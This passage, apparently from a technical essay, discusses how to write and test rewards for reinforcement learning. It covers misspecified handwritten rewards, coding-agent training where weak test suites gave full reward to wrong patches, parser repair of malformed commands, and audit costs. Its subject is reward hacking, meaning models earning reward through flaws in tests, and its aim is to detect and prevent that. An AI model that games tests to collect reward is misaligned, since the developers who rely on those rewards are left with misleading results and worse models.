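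Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same task. They found that 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they chose. (No whole number out of 30 gives 68%, so this figure presumably excludes some experts.) More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best possible policy differed significantly from what they wanted, even in this simple world.

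Many experts treated the reward as a rating of each situation, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time. In an invented example, a designer gives 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, and −1 for being both. Each rating looks sensible. But an agent that makes a 20-step round trip between water and food, and spends 7 steps neither hungry nor thirsty, 7 only hungry and 6 both, earns 7 + 3.5 − 6 = 4.5 points. An agent that stays at the water and never eats earns about 10 over the same 20 steps.

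Comparing these two trajectories by hand would expose the fault before training. But no group in the study wrote such tests, so although the result shows how often trial and error fails, it does not show how many of those failures tests would have prevented.

### Choosing the next test case

A designer who does write tests still has to think of the right situations. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let a program suggest them. The designer writes reward weights w̃ that work in a few environments M₁, M₂ and so on. The program treats these weights as evidence about the true weights w*, using the formula

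P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp[β Σ R(w*; w̃, Mᵢ)]

Here R(w*; w̃, Mᵢ) is the return, under the true weights, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in environment Mᵢ, and β sets the designer's assumed reliability. The program keeps many candidate values for w* and proposes the environment expected to narrow them down most. The designer then revises the reward, and the process repeats.

On an empty road, for example, the car drives the same way whether the collision penalty is 50 or 500, so the designer's choice of 50 reveals little. With the stalled van in the way, a penalty of 50 makes the car scrape past and 500 makes it wait. The program would therefore rank a question about the van above one about the empty road.

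He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that has to change lanes among other cars and obstacles, using a reward with six terms. With simulated designers, whose true reward was known, the method improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments more quickly. They also tried it with robotics experts, whose true reward was unknown. They conclude from both sets of experiments that the method uncovers harder scenarios and speeds up reward design.

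This is closer to a fair test than Booth's study because it compares ways of working. But the task was simplified, and the method assumes that some choice of weights produces the right behaviour everywhere. He and Dragan also warn that failures can remain hidden if the environments available during development differ too much from those in deployment.

### Do stronger tests train better models?

Researchers can make this comparison for language models without a group of designers. They can train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the original tests and one with stronger ones, then compare the copies on other tasks. Rajan cites two such experiments, with apparently opposite results, and makes no claim of his own about training.

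*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, in five pairs of 400-step runs. One run in each pair used the original tests, about three per task. The other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The paper also used the generated tests to grade both models on 292 held-out tasks.

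The model trained on the extra tests did 0.20 percentage points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This ruled out a loss of 1.5 points or more, the threshold for harm set before training. Two other small models gave similar bounds. The weaker tests had, however, inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

GRPO helps explain why giving so much reward to wrong programs did so little harm. Suppose that, out of eight attempts, three are correct, two are wrong but pass the weak tests, and three fail. The five passing attempts each score 1, which is 0.375 above the group's average, so training makes the correct and the wrong programs more likely to the same degree. It favours wrong programs only when every passing attempt in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

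The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow in the main experiment, or in longer, 800-step runs with the two other models. The models had already written most of the characteristic wrong answers before training. Training with the weak tests had failed to correct existing mistakes, and there was no sign that the models were learning new ways to exploit the tests.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on repairs to real software projects. They audited 17,861 tasks whose tests already rejected the faulty code and accepted the reference solution. For 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch still earned the full reward. They strengthened the tests and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new ones.

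In *Arctic-SWE*, the model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every step where the team compared the two models. It solved 59.1% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other model never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. But most of the paper's comparisons rest on one run per version. A consistent lead within one pair of runs is weaker evidence than the same lead in five pairs, because a chance event early in a run can affect every later step.

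### How both results can be true

| | MBPP comparison | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Task | write a short function | repair a project in up to 100 turns |
| Model | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Training tasks found to have weak tests | 77 of 250 | all 4,889 |
| Improvement from training | about 2 points | about 12 points with the stronger tests |
| Advantage of the stronger tests | 0.2 points | at least 3.6 points |

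The MBPP models improved by only about 2 points, so the tests had little room to make a difference. Most of their tasks also had adequate tests, while Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks with weak ones. A rough calculation can adjust for both differences. In *Arctic-SWE*, weak tests removed 3.6 of the 11.7 points of improvement, or 31%. On MBPP, 31% of tasks had weak tests, so if the loss is proportional to their share, it should be about 10% of the improvement, or 0.2 points. The study found the same difference. The close match is partly luck, given the wide interval, but it shows that the two results don't conflict.

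In the MBPP comparison, some of the extra tests in the stronger test suite rejected correct programs, which would reduce any advantage it had. In *Arctic-SWE*, weak tests could do harm in a way that was absent on MBPP, because the system retired a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. If the tests were weak, it could retire a task that the model had never properly solved and could still have learned from.

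In a second experiment in *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues selected 7,500 tasks whose description, tests and reference solution agreed, after rewriting some descriptions, and compared them with 7,500 rejected tasks. The selected tasks produced better models at all five steps compared. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of auditing tasks, because a team that skipped the audit would train on a mixture of good and bad tasks rather than only rejected ones.

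The benefit looks smaller in the best models from the full training runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset with unchanged tests reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on the selected tasks from three datasets reached 65.0%. Both scored 38.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro, and the second scored slightly lower than the first on the repaired version, 59.7% against 60.5%. The two runs differed in some training settings, so the 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified may not come from the better tasks alone.

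### Gains from the code around the tests

Some of the clearest improvements in *Arctic-SWE* came from reward code outside the test suites. A coding agent has to write its commands in a fixed format, and the software that runs the agent often repairs a malformed command. If the attempt then succeeds, training rewards the malformed command along with the rest of the attempt.

To find such problems, Liu and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could sometimes solve. With a sound training system, the model should eventually learn nearly all of them. With an existing public set-up, the reward climbed to about 70% and then collapsed by pass 11 through the tasks. When the team gave zero reward to invalid attempts, the model reached 74.5% but started to collapse at pass 42. The check for invalid attempts looked at each command only after a parser had repaired some of the errors.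 Checking the model's raw output as well prevented the collapse, and the reward peaked at 87.3%. Further fixes outside the reward function raised it to 95.8%.

The team also wrote 13 ordinary unit tests by hand, each a malformed turn with one error. The earlier check let 6 through, and the check on the raw output rejected all 13. In one test, a command appears twice with different contents. The first version only lists files, but several public parsers delete a folder.

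It also helped to have a measure outside the reward, because a team that watched only the reward could easily have kept a worse model. In the long training run on the selected tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model reached its best score on SWE-bench Verified, 64.2%, at step 250. Over the next 200 steps it lost 8.6 points, while its adjusted training reward fell by only 3.4%. The adjusted reward counted every retired task as solved, but when Liu and colleagues retested a sample of these tasks, the average reward had fallen from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500.

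### What the work costs

Finding faults can take little money or time. Rajan paid $1.43 in model fees to attack the tests of 50 tasks, and $45.88 to compare 873 rewarded patches with their reference solutions, or about five cents per patch. Redwood Research guessed that the audit Anthropic missed would have taken a few person-hours.

Repairs cost more when people have to make them. Repairing SWE-bench Pro took 404 engineer-hours. Liu and colleagues used language models instead of engineers, and rejected 10,361 of their 17,861 working tasks. Strengthening the tests later recovered 4,909 of the rejected tasks, so discarding every faulty task would have wasted useful data.

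A team can audit its test suites before training and repair those for the worst tasks first. On MBPP, 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the reward given in error. Sampling 16 answers per task from the untrained model predicted fairly well which tasks would receive that reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Stronger tests can also make training progress look slower. In *Arctic-SWE*, the model trained with stronger tests had mastered 29.0% of its training tasks by step 250, compared with 40.9% for the other model, but it did better on new problems. Someone who looked only at the training curve would wrongly conclude that the stronger tests had done harm.

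These studies contain no comparable figures on working time for handwritten rewards, but a simple calculation can stand in for them. If a check takes two hours and finds a serious fault in 5% of rewards, it saves time on average when a failed run wastes more than 40 hours of work. If the true rate of serious faults is near the 53% in Booth's study, the check saves time when a failed run wastes more than about half a working day.

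### Objections

Tests are finite, and the optimiser searches everything they leave out. This problem gets worse as models improve. In Rajan's audit, the newer attacker beat the same tests on more than twice as many tasks. Tests only have to cover the bad behaviour that training reaches, and samples from the model show some of it. But the MBPP models were small, and a stronger agent may find a shortcut that appears in no early sample. Engineers therefore need to repeat the attack on the tests with each new model, and to keep at least one measure out of the reward in case the attack misses something.

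The requirements can be wrong, and the process then produces the wrong reward. Comparing several descriptions of the same task catches some of these errors. In *Arctic-SWE*, the reference solution did not fix the described problem in 926 tasks, and in another 1,233 the description omitted something the tests required, so the team had to add it. Such a comparison cannot catch a mistake that all the descriptions share. The experts in Booth's study, however, knew exactly what they wanted and still failed to express it, so a correct requirement is available for that kind of error.

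A designer can also tune a reward until its tests pass, which is still trial and error. Suppose a test suite accepts 5% of bad rewards and a designer adjusts the weights 44 times, as in the Lunar Lander study. If each adjustment produced an unrelated bad reward, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90%. Real drafts resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the danger remains. As with automatically fitted weights, the remedy is to hold some tests back and run them once at the end. Training with a second discount factor or algorithm would also reveal some of the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

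Finally, the process slows research down. Most of it isn't worth the effort for a quick experiment on a standard benchmark, where the reward already exists and a failed run wastes only minutes. Model checking in particular needs a formal model and someone who can write temporal formulas. The objection is much weaker for a handful of assertions, which take less time than a training run and keep working after the next code change.

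### Which activity suits which reward

The benefits and drawbacks of this discipline depend on whether somebody can say what the correct reward is. Masud and colleagues divide rewards for software tasks into those that come from running tools, such as compilers and tests, and those that come from learned models. Tool-based rewards give the same result whichever model is being trained, while a learned judge can drift as models change. Handwritten rewards with a few terms are easier to check than either kind.

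| Activity | A few explicit terms | A test suite | A learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specifications | one per term, with its unit, range and weight | one per task, compared with the tests and the reference solution | for the labelling instructions and the surrounding code |
| Tests before training | exact, and cheap to run on handwritten trajectories | reference solutions, stubs and known wrong answers | pairs with an obvious winner, and changes that should have no effect, repeated to average out noise |
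| Model checking | practicable if the inputs are few and have a limited range | rarely practicable for the programs being graded | impracticable for the judge, but possible for simple rules around it |
| Monitoring | one curve per term, plus a measure of the task | audits of high-scoring attempts, plus hidden tests | essential, with an outside measure that doesn't rely on a similar judge |

Many rewards combine these kinds, and the order in which the code applies them matters. Posterior-GRPO, which Masud and colleagues describe, adds a learned judge's score for the model's reasoning only after the program has passed its tests. An engineer can check this rule by giving a failing program the judge's highest possible score and confirming that the total reward is still zero.
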